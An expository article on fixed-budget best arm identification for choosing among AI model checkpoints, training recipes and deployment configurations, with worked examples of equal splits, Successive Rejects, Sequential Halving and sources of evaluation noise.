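# Best arm identification under a fixed budget for choosing an AI training or deployment policy

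## Choosing one policy from several with a limited number of trials

Best arm identification is the statistical problem of finding which of several options has the highest true average performance, using a limited number of trials. Each trial gives one noisy measurement of one option, and at the end someone must choose a single option. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary row of slot machines with unknown payouts, so the literature calls an option an arm and a trial a pull. Agronomists comparing grains, hospitals comparing treatments, and AI developers choosing one of several model versions to ship all face this problem.

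In *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, Xie, He and Cao (2026) study a typical AI case, in which a team must choose one configuration of a large language model for a task. A configuration combines a model, a prompting technique and a temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), and its score is its average over a set of benchmark examples. Running every configuration on every example is expensive and mostly unnecessary, since their method often found a configuration about as good as the best one at 1–2% of that cost. In *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) treat the choice among whole models on a fixed benchmark the same way.

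### Eight candidates and 4,000 trials

Take a developer with eight candidates, A to H. They might be eight saved versions of a model from different points in training, or one model under eight different instructions; a candidate is simply a policy that the developer could adopt. A trial runs one candidate on one task, and a grader marks the result as a pass or a fail. The developer can afford 4,000 graded trials. That total, fixed before the experiment starts, is the budget. The developer never sees the true pass rates, which are these:

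| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gap | – | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A candidate's gap is the difference between its true mean score and the best candidate's. The difficulty of the problem depends largely on the gaps, because the number of trials needed to tell two candidates apart grows as one over the square of the gap. Ruling out B therefore takes roughly seventy times as many trials as ruling out H.

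Suppose the developer splits the budget evenly, 500 trials each, and adopts the candidate with the highest observed pass rate. The difference between the observed rates of A and B has a standard error of √((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33)/500) ≈ 0.029, about the size of the gap itself. By the normal approximation, B scores higher than A about 15% of the time, C does so about 5% of the time, and H almost never does. Much of the budget goes to candidates that a few dozen trials would have ruled out, so moving those trials to the stronger candidates could do better than an even split.

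### Two measures of error

The misidentification probability is the chance that the candidate chosen at the end is not the best. Simple regret is how far the chosen candidate's true mean falls short of the best one's: zero if the developer adopts A, 0.03 for B, 0.25 for H. Its expected value weights each gap by the chance of ending up with that candidate:

expected simple regret = Σ gap(i) × P(the developer chooses i)

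When scores lie between 0 and 1, a wrong choice loses at least the smallest gap and at most 1. Expected simple regret therefore lies between the smallest gap times the misidentification probability and the misidentification probability itself, as Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010) point out in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*. They conclude that a theorist can study the misidentification probability alone without harm. That is right for the exponential rate at which errors vanish as the budget grows, but at a budget of 4,000 the two measures can still rank rules differently. Suppose one rule adopts A 85% of the time and otherwise B, while another adopts A 97% of the time and otherwise H. The second rule makes a fifth as many mistakes, but its expected regret is higher, at 0.0075 against 0.0045.

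Simple regret is usually the right measure for adopting a policy, because a policy that is nearly the best is worth nearly as much as the best. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, describe simple regret as a linear loss and the misidentification probability as a 0–1 loss, under which all wrong answers are equally bad. A 0–1 loss fits when the goal is to identify the winner, for example when a team wants to publish the claim that one training method beats the rest. It fits poorly when the top candidates nearly tie. If B's true rate were 0.699, the even split would rank B above A about 49% of the time, but choosing B would lower the true rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, prefer simple regret because a right-or-wrong criterion ignores how close the chosen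 candidate is to the best.

A compromise is to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and require a high probability of a good selection, meaning a candidate within δ of the best. With δ = 0.04, both A and B would count as good. Many older procedures have a guarantee for finding the best candidate when it leads all others by at least δ. Hong and colleagues report counterexamples showing that this guarantee does not always extend to making a good selection when several candidates are within δ of the best.

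### Earning, certifying and choosing

How an experimenter should use 4,000 trials depends on their purpose. A doctor testing treatments for a severe disease also wants to heal the patients in the study, so each use of a poor treatment counts as a loss. The goal is then to minimize cumulative regret, the sum over all trials of the difference between the best candidate's mean and the mean of the candidate used. The even split does badly on this measure because it yields 440 fewer expected passes than running A every time.

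If the trials are benchmark runs, those 440 failures harm nobody. Bubeck and colleagues give the example of a cosmetics firm that tests several formulas of a cream before selling one, and only the quality of the cream it sells matters. According to Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, one may disregard the participants' welfare when they are few relative to the population that will live with the choice. A developer who runs the trials on live users should check that this condition holds before applying the rest of the theory.

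When rewards during the trial don't matter, the problem has two versions. Under fixed confidence, the experimenter sets an acceptable error rate in advance, say 5%, and keeps sampling until the data support an answer at that error rate. A good rule stops as early as possible. Under a fixed budget, the experimenter sets the number of trials and tries to minimize the chance of error at the end. The rule then returns its best guess, with no guarantee that it meets a chosen error rate. In the running example, even someone who knew all the pass rates would need about 10,400 evenly split trials to reduce the chance of confusing A with B to 5%, so a fixed-confidence rule that had to separate the two could easily exceed the budget of 4,000.

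Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* that, up to logarithmic factors, a fixed budget needs no more trials than fixed confidence for the same error rate. Suppose a fixed-confidence rule, set to error rate δ, finishes within 4,000 trials with probability at least 1 − δ. With a budget of 4,000 trials, one can run this rule and guess arbitrarily if it doesn't finish. The result can be wrong only if the rule finishes with a wrong answer or fails to finish, so the error probability is at most 2δ. But the right δ for a given budget depends on the unknown gaps between candidates, so their algorithm divides the budget into stages. It tries a very small δ first, stops the run if it doesn't finish within the stage, and tries a larger δ in the next. For two pass/fail candidates, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014)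 had already shown in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* that the fixed-budget problem is strictly easier as the error rate approaches zero.

Both versions require someone to choose either the budget or the error rate. Chick, Li and Hong (2026) object to this in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, and propose measuring the cost of trials and the cost of a wrong choice in the same units and minimising their sum. As a rough example, doubling the even split to 8,000 trials lowers the chance of confusing A with B from about 15% to about 7%, which raises the expected pass rate by 0.0024. If the adopted policy will handle a million tasks, that is about 2,400 more passes, so the extra 4,000 trials are worth running if one pass is worth more than about 1.7 graded trials. This seems a sensible check on any budget. Xie and colleagues build a similar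 trade-off into their stopping rule, but they note that most methods for evaluating language models still take the budget as given.

### Why a rule that earns well can choose badly

A rule built to earn reward during the trial is not necessarily good at finding the best candidate. The best-known family of such rules, upper confidence bound (UCB), always runs the candidate whose mean could most plausibly be the highest given the data so far. UCB therefore gives poor candidates a number of trials that grows only with the logarithm of the total, n. *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) reviews Lai and Robbins's 1985 result that no rule that does well on every problem can give them fewer in the long run. For candidate H, the formula gives about 7.4 × ln n trials, or about 60 out of 4,000, and each doubling of the budget adds only about five more.

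Bubeck and colleagues proved that this thrift has a price. Suppose a rule keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times some function ε(n), whatever the pass rates. Then for any set of three or more pass/fail candidates with distinct pass rates below 1, there is some ordering of them for which

expected simple regret ≥ (smallest gap / 2) × exp(−D × ε(n)),

where D is a constant that depends on the pass rates. (The proof also covers the tie between D and E in the example.) For a rule with logarithmic regret, ε(n) is ln n, and exp(−D ln n) equals n to the power −D. The final error can therefore fall no faster than polynomially in the budget.

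The proof considers the case where A fails every trial it gets. A rule with logarithmic regret has to treat such a candidate as poor and stop testing it after about C ln n trials, for some constant C. A fails each trial with probability 0.30, so the probability that it fails all of them is 0.30 to the power C ln n, or about n to the power −1.2C, which shrinks only polynomially as the budget n grows. If H has also failed all its trials, A and H can't be distinguished from the data, and the rule finds the best candidate at most half the time, averaged over the two ways of labelling them. The theorem is stated for "some ordering" because a rule that always recommended the first candidate on the list would be right whenever the best one happened to be listed first.

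A fixed split avoids this problem because A keeps its later trials even after an unlucky start. With n/K trials for each of K candidates, the chance that a given candidate overtakes the best is at most exp(−gap² × n/K), which falls exponentially as the budget grows. Other rules can improve the constant in the exponent, but none can make the chance of error fall faster than exponentially. In the example, increasing the budget tenfold to 40,000 trials cuts the chance of confusing A with B from 15% to about 0.06%.

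This result probably shouldn't worry someone with 4,000 trials very much, because the theorem describes large budgets. Bubeck and colleagues warn against applying it to smaller ones. In their simulations with 20 candidates, UCB beat the even split at moderate budgets because the even split kept spending trials on hopeless candidates. The budget in the running example is similarly moderate. For B, the Lai and Robbins formula gives about 475 × ln n trials, which at n = 4,000 is nearly the whole budget, so a rule designed to earn reward would still be exploring B when the trials ran out. Choosing the best candidate still requires more exploration of its close rivals than earning reward does, and the even split is a serious benchmark.

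### Where the model comes from

The problem predates the bandit vocabulary. Hong and colleagues trace it to agricultural and clinical experiments around 1950, when statisticians could test whether several grains had equal yields but, after rejecting equality, had no method for identifying the best one. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, treated this as a ranking problem and showed how to design an experiment for it. The field became known as ranking and selection. Because a harvest takes a season, the early procedures collected samples in a few large batches. From the 1990s, computer simulation made samples quick and easy to obtain, and procedures that adjust after every observation became dominant.

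Audibert and colleagues introduced the fixed-budget version to machine learning and proposed Successive Rejects, a rule that drops the worst-looking candidate at the end of each stage. The two traditions share a goal and differ mainly in their assumptions about noise. Ranking and selection typically assumes normally distributed outcomes with unknown variances, while the bandit literature assumes bounded scores or something similar. Later, the economists Kasy and Sautmann observed that standard field experiments test whether a programme has a significant effect, while a government or charity often wants to know which programme has the largest effect. They called this problem policy choice, proposed a rule for it called exploration sampling, and used the rule to select among six ways of recruiting farmers for an advice service in India. Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Policy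 Choice and Best Arm Identification* that policy choice is the same problem as best arm identification, and that its "policy regret" is simple regret.

### What the model assumes

Kasy and Sautmann state the first three of the following assumptions explicitly. The other two are easier to overlook because they are implicit in the decision to use the model.

1. Draws are independent. Each trial of a candidate gives fresh information about its mean. Five hundred trials on 50 tasks, each repeated ten times, generally say less about performance on new tasks than trials on 500 separate tasks.
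2. Each candidate has one fixed distribution of scores. A's pass rate is 0.70 on the first trial and on the last. Frozen model weights in a stable test environment come close to this; a hosted model that its provider updates without notice may not.
3. Trials do not influence one another. What B did an hour ago has no effect on how A scores now, which rules out candidates that write to a shared memory or compete for the same users.
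4. The score measures what matters. Every guarantee above concerns the mean of the score. If the grader favours answers that merely sound confident, a larger budget makes the developer more certain to adopt the most confident-sounding candidate.
5. The set of candidates is finite and fixed in advance. A developer who adds a ninth model halfway through, or keeps training A between trials, has changed which candidate is best and by how much, and earlier trials may no longer describe the choice at hand.

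## Deciding what counts as a candidate and what counts as a trial

Before comparing A to H, a developer must decide whether to adopt a trained model, a procedure for training models, or a model together with its prompt and settings. This choice determines what the true pass rate averages over, and therefore what one trial must consist of.

### Checkpoints, recipes and configurations

A checkpoint is one trained model with frozen weights. If the developer will ship those weights, a trial is one graded task. The true pass rate is an average over tasks and any randomness in the model's output.

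A recipe is a training procedure that someone will run again. According to Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a recipe includes every input that stays the same between runs: the starting model, the data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and a rule for which random choices may vary. They describe a checkpoint as "one sample from a recipe". A fine-tuning service that runs the same set-up for each customer is choosing a recipe, and so is an organisation that retrains its model whenever new data arrive. When the candidates are recipes, a trial is a complete training run with a fresh random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data), followed by an evaluation of the resulting model. A recipe's true pass rate is an average over all the models it could produce.

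A deployment configuration is a frozen model plus its prompt, the tools it can call, its temperature, and the limit on how many tokens (word fragments) it may generate. A trial is one task run under exactly those conditions.

The same data can show which model to ship without showing which recipe to use for future training. Suppose a developer trains recipes A and B once each, and B's model scores higher on enough tasks to leave no doubt that it is the better model. If the developer will ship one of these two models, B's is the right choice. B's run may have been lucky, but users will still benefit because they get the same weights that were tested. If the developer will retrain every month, A may still be the better recipe, in which case B's next run will probably be worse than A's.

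Published documentation rarely helps with the second choice. Choi and colleagues surveyed the model cards (the documentation that accompanies a released model) of 300 fine-tuned language models and found only three with results from more than one training run. Two cards stated that the released model was the best of three seeds. The best seed's results are fine for someone who downloads the weights but misleading for someone who reruns the recipe.

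### Why a recipe has two layers of noise

Suppose the developer runs a recipe r times and tests each resulting model on m fresh items. The score of model j on item i is then

score = μ + u(j) + e(i, j),

where μ is the recipe's true mean, u(j) is the amount by which run j happened to turn out better or worse than average, and e(i, j) is the pass-or-fail noise on a single item. The overall mean averages r independent draws of u and rm independent draws of e, so its variance is

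(run variance)/r + (item variance)/(rm).

For a pass/fail score the item variance is about p(1 − p), or 0.21 for A. Extra items shrink only the second term. With a single run, the first term stays at its full size however many items the developer uses. (If all the runs share one test set, their item noise is correlated and the formula needs a correction, which a later section covers.)

Suppose A and B are recipes with mean pass rates of 0.70 and 0.67, each run once, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between the two resulting models' true pass rates then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.028, nearly as large as the 0.03 gap between the means, so B's run produces the better model 14% of the time. The developer picks the wrong recipe 23% of the time with 500 items per model, 17% with 2,000, and 14% even with unlimited items. If A and B are instead frozen checkpoints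 with pass rates of 0.70 and 0.67, the developer picks the wrong one 15%, 2% and 0% of the time.

More runs remove this floor. Five runs of 100 items each use the same 500 graded items per recipe as before, but lower the error from 23% to 17%. Five runs of 500 items lower it to 5%. For a fixed total number of items, spreading them over more runs always helps, and the only argument against doing so is the price of training. If one run costs as much as c graded items, the variance for a given outlay is lowest when

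m = √(c × item variance / run variance).

With c = 10,000 and a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.02, that is about 2,300 items per run. Once each model has been tested on that many items, it is better to save the remaining budget for another run than to test more items.

### How much training runs vary

Whether 0.02 is realistic depends on the kind of training, and recent measurements differ by a factor of about twenty. At the low end, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports downstream averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three pretraining runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores for its own outputs. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.0 point over three RL runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent, and three near-identical RL runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) differed by 0.8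 to 1.0 points on averages over sets of benchmarks. Within each RL experiment, all runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so these figures exclude variation from earlier stages of training.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of up to 2 points for some pretraining recipes at 1 billion parameters. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses three independent RL runs to estimate a margin of ±0.02 on the final pass rate. At the high end, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 0.05 for RL post-training.

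The table applies four of these figures to the choice between A and B, with one run per recipe except in the last column.

| Run-to-run standard deviation | Where it was about this size | Chance of confusing A with B, 500 items | Same, unlimited items | Runs per recipe for a 5% chance, unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 3B pretraining (*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*) | 16% | almost 0 | 1 |
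| 0.01 | RL of a 35B agent (*MLToolBench*) | 18% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1B pretraining, noisiest recipes (Magnusson and colleagues) | 23% | 14% | 3 |
| 0.05 | RL post-training (*What Broke & Why*) | 35% | 34% | 16 |

*What Broke & Why* recommends about 99 seeds per recipe to detect a 2-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 16 for a 5-point gain. These numbers are higher because they are for a significance test with 80% power, which has to limit false alarms as well as identify the better recipe. A developer who must adopt one of the recipes regardless can use fewer seeds.

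Most of these estimates rest on three runs, which is very few for estimating a standard deviation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, then repeated the training with two other seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured from single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, and did not have the budget to run them. The noise also depended on the metric, and the share of reasoning in Greek barely changed between seeds.

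Some of the spread between runs is evaluation noise. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated this noise from training variation using 761 fine-tuning runs on mathematics problems. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.0142, but almost all of it came from sampling only four answers per problem, and training contributed 0.0053. Sampling more answers takes minutes while another training run takes hours, so in that setting more evaluation was the better use of the budget.

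Chen and colleagues also found that two of six comparisons between training orders changed sign when they repeated the whole experiment. The largest difference, 0.062, came out at +0.010 and −0.015 on two reruns. The standard deviation between repetitions of that comparison was 0.036, although each repetition already averaged three seeds, and the variance expected from seed noise was only about a fifth of what they observed. They had singled out this comparison because it looked largest, and a pair they fixed in advance varied much less. Still, changing only the seed probably understates how much a recipe's results will vary when another team runs it six months later.

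An indicator that takes less compute is how much the score varies between the last few checkpoints of one run. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models and found that this variation correlates strongly across benchmarks with the noise from initialisation and data order (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). It can therefore show which benchmarks are noisy, but it can't replace the run-to-run standard deviation in the variance formula, as *What Broke & Why* warns.

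The formula holds for any distribution of run scores, but the error rates above assume a bell curve, which may not fit when some training runs fail outright. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's low-scoring run looks like such a failure, since 41% of its answers lacked the requested final line. Choi and colleagues used 36 recipes to train a detector of false answers, with 59 runs per recipe. With one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 fell below the required 0.70, several near chance. The mean was 0.884, a score that almost no run had. Of the 27 recipes whose mean met the requirement, 15 fell below it in more than one run in ten.

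A high mean is enough if someone tests each new model and retrains the failures. Choi and colleagues argue that users otherwise need to know the failure rate. It takes 22 runs without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the rate is below 10%. A cap on the failure rate works as a constraint alongside the mean, like the safety requirements in a later section.

### Trials of unequal cost

Setting a budget of 4,000 trials makes sense only when all trials cost about the same. Language model configurations can differ widely in price, so Xie and colleagues set the budget in money and take the cost of each example from published API prices. Their rule computes a Gittins index for each configuration and next tests the one with the highest index. The index is the lowest guaranteed score that would make it worthwhile to stop testing that configuration and take the guarantee instead. It is higher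 for a configuration that looks good, is still uncertain or is cheap to test.

The variance of the estimated difference between two candidates is smallest when each gets trials in proportion to its standard deviation divided by the square root of its cost per trial. If their standard deviations are similar and a trial of A costs four units while a trial of B costs one, B should get about twice as many trials. With 2,500 units, 413 trials of A and 848 of B give a 14.0% chance of choosing the worse one, against 15.3% for 500 trials each. This gain is small, so an equal split is reasonable even when one trial costs four times as much as the other.

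The difference in compute between an item and a training run matters far more. Khatri and colleagues compared design choices for RL on an 8-billion-parameter model, using up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Five runs of that maximum size for each of eight recipes would take 640,000 GPU-hours, more than the little over 400,000 that their entire study used. Few developers have the compute for that many full-scale trials, so they train smaller models, or train for less time, and hope that the ranking holds at full scale.

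### Small runs as proxies for large ones

A small run measures how good a recipe is at small scale. In the bandit model, the small version of each recipe is an arm with its own true mean, and the best arm at small scale may not be the best at full scale. Repeating the small runs reduces noise but not the bias from testing at a smaller scale, so a developer with unlimited small runs would become certain of the small-scale winner but could still choose a recipe that is worse than another at full scale.

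Magnusson and colleagues measured how often a ranking of datasets at a small model size holds at a larger one. They pretrained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds. They ranked the datasets by benchmark accuracy at a small size, then checked whether each pair had the same order in the mean of the three 1-billion-parameter runs. Rankings at 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right. None of the eight methods they tried for extrapolating from several small sizes was more accurate for the same compute. They also found that the probability a small model assigns to the correct answer often predicts the large-scale winner better than the small model's accuracy does.

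The 80% average includes many easy pairs, so the figure is presumably lower for close rivals such as A and B. The figure also depends on the benchmark. Heineman and colleagues compared the spread of scores between models with the noise within a training run. The ratio of spread to noise explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often small models picked the right dataset, while neither quantity alone explained much. A developer can compute this ratio from the small runs and drop the benchmarks on which it is low.

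Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object to the usual protocol, which trains every small model with the same settings. A team that adopts a dataset will tune its training settings to that dataset, so the right target is each dataset's best tuned result. In one of their comparisons, a slight increase in the learning rate (the size of each training step) reversed the order of two versions of a dataset. Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate η. The change in validation loss is approximately

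−η × (alignment of the training and validation gradients) + (η²/2) × (a curvature term).

At a very small learning rate η, the first term dominates and reflects how well the data suit the task. At ordinary rates, the second term can outweigh it and flip the ranking. They therefore propose training the small models at a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between small and large tuned models was below 0.75 at standard rates and above 0.92 at the lower ones. If the scores are roughly normal, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to about 78% and 88% of pairs in the right order. The first figure is close to the 80% reported by Magnusson and colleagues. The lower rate seems well worth trying for pretraining data, but neither study went beyond 1 billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger.

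For RL, Khatri and colleagues found that methods that lead at small compute can fall behind at large compute. They therefore fit a curve to the early part of each run,

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is compute, R₀ the starting pass rate, A the ceiling that the run approaches (not candidate A), C_mid the compute at which it has made half of its gain, and B the steepness. Two recipes with the same pass rate today can have different ceilings. In one case, higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The fitted curve for their largest run, based on the first 50,000 GPU-hours, closely matched the results up to 100,000. That is good evidence for extrapolating by a factor of two, and much weaker evidence for extrapolating by a factor of a hundred.

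Small runs are therefore better suited to drawing up a shortlist than to making the final choice. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking the top few datasets from the small-scale ranking and measuring how far the best of them fell short of the true winner after full tuning. With standard learning rates and a short list, the gap could exceed 0.25 in validation loss. With the low rates, the gap was consistently smaller.

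### Rankings that depend on the token limit

Deployment configurations need no retraining, so their trials take little compute, but a trial under the wrong conditions can also lead to the wrong choice. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, August 2026) varied only the maximum number of tokens a model could generate. It tested four open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,017 problems from three benchmarks, at seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 answers, all at temperature zero. Answers cut off by the limit counted as wrong.

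The clearest reversal came on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens but trailed it by 77.6% to 94.9% at 4,096. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, beat the 70B model at 512 tokens (21.2% to 13.6%), but the 70B model had the highest score of any model at 1,024 tokens, with 40.9%. The change of leader on the third benchmark, MATH-500, was not statistically significant, and neither was GPT-OSS's one-point lead on GPQA-Diamond at 4,096 tokens.

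Part of the effect is that some models write longer answers and run out of room. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B still hit the limit on 59.7% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3. On MATH-500 at that limit, GPT-OSS led over all problems, but Qwen-3 led on those that all four models had finished. A second effect is what Guedes de Souza and Panisson call overthinking. On 3–19% of items, depending on the model and benchmark, a model gave a complete correct answer at one limit and a complete wrong one at a higher limit.

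Truncated answers should count in the score when the goal is to choose what to deploy, because a user whose answer stops halfway has not got an answer, even though a researcher studying reasoning ability would correct for them. The four models are weak by late-2026 standards and the study did not include dedicated reasoning models, so the size of the reversals may not carry over to current systems. But one such reversal among a developer's own candidates is enough to make the developer adopt the wrong one.

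Trials should therefore use the token limit, prompt and tools that the adopted policy will have in deployment. Trials with a more generous limit would measure a configuration that nobody will use. If the limit is still undecided, the same model at 1,024 and at 4,096 tokens counts as two candidates, with different pass rates and different costs per trial. Testing eight models at seven limits would make 56 candidates and leave about 71 trials for each, so it helps to rule out limits that are too slow or too expensive before the first trial.

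## Splitting the budget equally or eliminating candidates in stages

After defining candidates A to H and what counts as a trial, the developer needs a rule for dividing the 4,000 trials among the candidates. The simplest rule fixes each candidate's share in advance. Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving drop the weakest candidates in stages and use the remaining trials on the rest. After each trial, UCB-E chooses which candidate to test next.

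### The equal split

Splitting n trials equally among K candidates gives each one n/K trials. At 500 trials each, B has a 15% chance of scoring above A, and C has a 5% chance. These events overlap because an unlucky run for A makes both more likely, so the chance of adopting a candidate other than A is about 18% rather than 20%. Expected simple regret is about 0.006, or 0.6 of a percentage point.

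The equal split is practical because all the trials can run at the same time, nobody has to look at interim results, and every candidate gets the same sample size. There is little reason to use anything else with only two candidates, a case in which Audibert and colleagues describe the equal split as optimal.

Under an equal split, every added candidate takes trials away from the best ones, however bad it is. If the developer added eight hopeless models, A and B would get 250 trials each, and the chance of confusing them would rise from 15% to about 24%.

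### Successive Rejects

Successive Rejects, which Audibert and colleagues introduced, runs in K − 1 phases. In each phase it gives every surviving candidate the same number of new trials, and at the end it drops the one with the lowest observed pass rate over all its trials so far. The last survivor is the winner. By the end of phase k, each survivor has had a total of

n(k) = (n − K) / (L × (K + 1 − k)), rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

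The factor K + 1 − k is the number of candidates in phase k, and the constant L keeps the total within the budget. For eight candidates, L is about 2.218, and (4,000 − 8)/2.218 is about 1,800. Each survivor's running total is therefore about 1,800 divided by the number of candidates in that phase.

| Phase | Candidates | New trials each | Total trials each by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 225 | 225 |
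| 2 | 7 | 33 | 258 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 300 |
| 4 | 5 | 60 | 360 |
| 5 | 4 | 90 | 450 |
| 6 | 3 | 150 | 600 |
| 7 | 2 | 300 | 900 |

The schedule uses 3,993 trials. If A and B are the finalists, each has had 900 trials, and the chance of confusing them is 8.5% instead of 15%.

A also has to reach the final. The rule drops A early only if A has the lowest observed rate among the survivors, which is very unlikely while D to H remain. A is most likely to be dropped in phase 6, when the three survivors are usually A, B and C. After 600 trials each, there is about a 1.5% chance that both rivals are ahead of A. In some of those runs, B would have gone on to beat A anyway. Occasionally, C reaches the final instead of B and beats A. Overall, Successive Rejects misses A about 10% of the time, against 18% for the equal split, and expected simple regret falls by about half, to 0.003.

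### Sequential Halving

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a rule that drops candidates faster. Sequential Halving divides the budget into log₂ K equal rounds (rounding the number of rounds up), shares each round's trials equally among the survivors, and then drops the worse half. In a round with S survivors, each gets

n / (S × log₂ K) new trials, rounded down.

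With eight candidates, there are three rounds of about 1,330 trials each. All eight candidates get 166 trials each in the first round, four get 333 more each in the second, and two get 666 more each in the third.

The result depends on whether the developer reuses trials from earlier rounds. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (Khair and Komiyama, 2026) points out that the original Sequential Halving ranks candidates only on the current round's trials, whereas Successive Rejects uses all trials so far. With only the final round's 666 trials per candidate, the chance of confusing A with B is 12%. Pooling all three rounds gives each finalist 1,165 trials and reduces that chance to 6%. Starting afresh presumably makes the mathematics easier because each round is then independent of the last, but it discards useful data when the model is frozen and the test is stable.

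Eliminating candidates this quickly puts A at more risk early on. A finishes outside the top four in the first round, and is eliminated, about 0.3% of the time. Only the top two survive the second round, and B and C both beat A about 4% of the time on new trials alone or 2% with pooling. Over all rounds, the original version misses A about 13% of the time and the pooled version about 8%. Pooled Sequential Halving does slightly better than Successive Rejects here because half of the candidates are far behind A, so dropping them after 166 trials adds almost no risk of missing A.

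### Two measures of how hard the problem is

The guarantees for these rules depend on the gaps through two summary numbers, H1 and H2 (neither has anything to do with candidate H). Audibert and colleagues define the first as

H1 = Σ 1/gap(i)²,

summed over all the candidates, with the best one counted as if its gap were the smallest gap in the set. B contributes 1/0.03² ≈ 1,111, A contributes the same again, C contributes 400, and the other five add only 285 between them. H1 is therefore about 2,908. Some later papers, including Khair and Komiyama's, leave out the best candidate's own term, which would make it about 1,797.

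The second measure ranks the candidates from best to worst and takes

H2 = the largest value of i/gap(i)², where i is the candidate's rank.

B ranks second, so its value is 2/0.03² ≈ 2,222. C's value is 3/0.05² = 1,200, and no other candidate's exceeds 500. H2 is the largest of these values, about 2,222.

Both numbers indicate roughly how many trials it takes to find the best candidate with reasonable probability. They are never far apart, since H1 always lies between H2 and L × H2 (4,929 in the example). Both depend mostly on the closest rivals. If B's true rate were 0.69, H2 would rise to 20,000, but making candidate H much worse would leave H2 unchanged.

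### Why the guarantee is empty at 4,000 trials

For Successive Rejects, Audibert and colleagues proved that

misidentification probability ≤ K(K − 1)/2 × exp(−(n − K)/(L × H2)).

With the example's numbers, the bound is 28 × exp(−3,992/4,929), or about 12.5. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this budget. The true probability is about 10%.

The bound is loose largely because of the last step in its proof. Suppose the rule drops A at the end of phase k. It has dropped only k − 1 candidates before that, so at least one of the k truly worst candidates is still in, and A scored no higher than that one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely an average of scores between 0 and 1 is to fall far from its mean. It implies that a candidate with gap Δ has at most an exp(−mΔ²) chance of matching or beating A's average after m trials each. Adding up these chances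 over all the phases and candidates gives a bound of 0.83 for the example. The last step replaces every term in the sum with the largest one, which raises the bound to 12.5.

The bound is already loose before the last step. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 44% on the chance that B catches up with A after 900 trials, but the actual chance is 8.5%. The limit is so high because the inequality has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1. The final bound falls below 1 only at around 16,400 trials, when the actual chance of confusing A with B in the final round is about 0.3%.

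The bound for Sequential Halving has the same problem. As Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, restate it, the error is at most

3 log₂ K × exp(−n/(8 × H2 × log₂ K)),

which is about 8.3 here. That looks better than 12.5, but this bound would not fall below 1 until the budget reached about 117,000 trials. Lalitha and colleagues attribute the factor of 8 in the exponent to the method of proof, so the comparison is no evidence that Sequential Halving is the worse rule.

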